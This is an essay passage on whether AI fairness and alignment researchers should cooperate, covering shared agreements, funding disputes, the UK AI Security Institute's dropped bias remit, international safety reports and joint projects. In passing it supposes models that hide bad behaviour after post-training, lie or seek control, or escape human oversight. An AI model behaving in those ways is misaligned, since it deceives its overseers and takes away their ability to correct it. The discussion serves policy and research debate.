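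In *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, based their argument on institutions (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). Britain was then investing £100 million in a new AI taskforce and planning a safety summit. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and wanted a sociotechnical approach, which many fairness researchers already take.

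If bias in AI systems stems from the institutions that build and use them, fairness and alignment researchers have another reason to cooperate. A laboratory might rely on an employee to watch a powerful model and stop it if it misbehaves, much as Uber relied on the operator of its self-driving car. Fairness researchers have spent years studying what happens when organizations depend on people to correct a machine, and alignment researchers will need to know what they have found.

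In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) argue that the two communities could cooperate even if they never agreed on why AI is dangerous. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave the underlying dispute alone. They recommend this approach when the dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

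A legislature might consider requiring developers to give approved researchers access to each model as it was before and after post-training. A fairness researcher would want to know whether post-training had changed which applicants the model favours, while an alignment researcher would want to know whether it had taught the model to hide bad behaviour. They could disagree completely about the risk of extinction and still both support the law.

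Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle. In the example, the alignment researcher might later decide that the most capable models are too dangerous to share, and the coalition would split over a question it had never discussed. They also warn against agreeing on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Such an agreement could be worse than none because it makes the remaining disagreements harder to discuss.

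Stix and Maas suggest four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from manipulation and unaccountable control. They list algorithmic bias among the harms of AI but do not include discrimination in the four areas. Their historical evidence is mixed. Technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems, while nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence. But Stix and Maas chose only a few cases, and the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems may have succeeded for reasons other than their unity.

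### Arguments for staying apart

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some fairness researchers objected that it focused on speculative risks and ignored the harm that AI companies were already causing.

Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints that fairness and alignment researchers make about each other. Fairness researchers say that alignment researchers attract funding and students, get sympathetic people into influential positions and "hijack" the public conversation. They also say that alignment researchers are too similar to one another to speak for humanity. Some alignment researchers deny that they have more resources. They complain that fairness researchers dismiss the risk of losing control of AI without a sound argument, and that fixing biased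 algorithms while ignoring this risk is like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic.

Many fairness researchers also fear being co-opted. If everyone accepted that bias is a form of misalignment, a company could assign it to an alignment team and treat it as a technical problem, without involving lawyers or affected people. Some critics already think that the word "misalignment" hides who is responsible. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety must cover threats to individuals and vulnerable groups as well as to all of humanity. Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that the speech still tied policy firmly to "safe AI", although many people applauded it.

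The other side's argument is about priorities. Effective altruists, who try to put money and effort where they will do the most good, usually ask whether a problem is large, tractable and neglected. Some argue on their forums that bias is a real problem but already gets plenty of attention from technology companies and the media, so their small community should work on something else. Others on the forums worry that this argument can lead people to treat bias as no problem at all.

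Roytburg and Miller's numbers only weakly support this argument. They found about as many papers on safety alone as on ethics alone, although much of that safety research probably has nothing to do with losing control of AI. The forum argument also compares whole subjects, but funders pay for particular projects. Many people study bias, but testing whether a model trained to discriminate would also lie or seek control is probably more neglected than either subject as a whole, and the results would interest both communities.

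Roytburg and Miller describe another objection, that engineers find it hard to act on fairness researchers' calls for justice or inclusivity. This is true of some fairness research, but Hardt and colleagues' rule for equalizing error rates is at least as precise as most definitions of alignment. The difficulty is more often choosing between precise rules that conflict.

Bristow and colleagues consider the most basic disagreement to be over how likely AI is to escape human control. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while fairness researchers think this is impossible or very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Much of the quarrel over money follows from this, because a person who thinks the risk is negligible will see money spent on it as a loss to people whom algorithms are harming now.

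### How governments divided the subject

For a time, the United States treated bias as a safety issue. According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* addressed discrimination and bias under the principle of safe and effective systems. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The institute was concerned mainly with dangers such as chemical weapons and loss of control, but Meyer (2025) reported in *Fortune* that its remit had also included societal risks such as bias.

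On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, was among the experts who objected, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

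The announcement also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, the government said in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that security had always been the team's priority. Both statements could be nearly true if the institute had never done much work on bias.

The institute's remit still included loss of control. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, but that they were not politicians and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He had a point about some cases, since no scientist can determine whether a picture of ten doctors should show four women or five. But a scientist can measure how often a product misclassifies darker-skinned women without making a political decision,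 and research on keeping AI under human control also requires a political assumption about which humans should have control.

In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports sociotechnical solutions to discrimination. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the AI Security Institute's first grant scheme, which offered researchers up to £200,000 for work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human oversight. Research on whether biased models are also harder to control would not fit easily into either programme. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, so the two subjects also seem to belong to different departments.

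Kyle's letter cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a reason to take loss of control seriously. That edition classified both loss of control and bias as malfunctions, which is roughly how someone who considers bias a form of misalignment would classify them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a section on loss of control but none on bias. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain that after consultation they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, according to a footnote. They intend the report to complement broader assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. Ignorance of fairness research does not seem to explain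 the change, because the writing group included Kasirzadeh and Stix, who had both argued for bringing the fairness and alignment communities closer.

Roytburg and Miller say that landmark international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness. They cite the 2025 edition, which did cover bias, so their criticism fits the edition published two months after their paper much better.

Fairness researchers feared that the safety field would absorb their subject, but in Britain and in the international reports, the people in charge of safety work dropped bias as soon as they wanted a narrower focus. Keeping bias research separate from safety may protect it better, provided that somebody funds it. But a focus on frontier models is a poor reason to exclude bias in particular, since the hiring studies found that post-training, which developers apply to their newest models, can create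 preferences that were barely there before.

### Joint work so far

Cooperation has been most productive when one community has used its methods on the other's problems. Researchers used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to remove a gender shortcut with SHIFT, and Karvonen and Marks used it to reduce hiring bias. Their experiments also gave alignment researchers evidence about how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. Domingues and colleagues included discrimination in a study of how misalignment spreads. These projects required only a research team interested in a neighbouring problem, not a joint institute or an agreement about extinction.

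Meetings between fairness and alignment researchers have so far produced mainly plans. In November 2023, a two-day workshop at Stanford brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted it, reported that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, although participants were unsure what role such groups should have. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* later found significant overlap in what the two communities want from AI and proposed research areas that both could work on.

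One of Roytburg and Miller's three proposals is a shared benchmark that tests whether a model resists attempts to make it break its rules and whether it treats social groups fairly. This could discourage developers from improving one at the expense of the other. But suppose that model A resists 95% of the attacks and has a 12-point gap between the interview rates of two groups, while model B resists 80% and has a one-point gap. Combining these results into a single score requires deciding how many successful attacks are as bad as a one-point gap, and the benchmark's designers have no special authority to decide that. Publishing both numbers would avoid the problem, although developers could then advertise whichever was better.

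Their second proposal is joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They wrote their paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Although the association's name combines the two subjects, they note that its call for papers still tends to separate them into different tracks. There is little public sign that any large funder set up a programme for both communities in 2026.

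Fairness and alignment researchers could also exchange methods. Interpretability could help with audits for bias, as it already has in a few experiments. Fairness researchers could contribute participatory design, in which the people a system affects help decide what it should do. This could help alignment researchers, who need some account of the values people should apply when supervising systems whose work is too complex for one person to check. A hospital could try participatory design on a small scale by asking patients to help choose what its algorithm predicts. Patients who work shifts and live far from the clinic might well have warned designers against treating low medical bills as a sign of good health.
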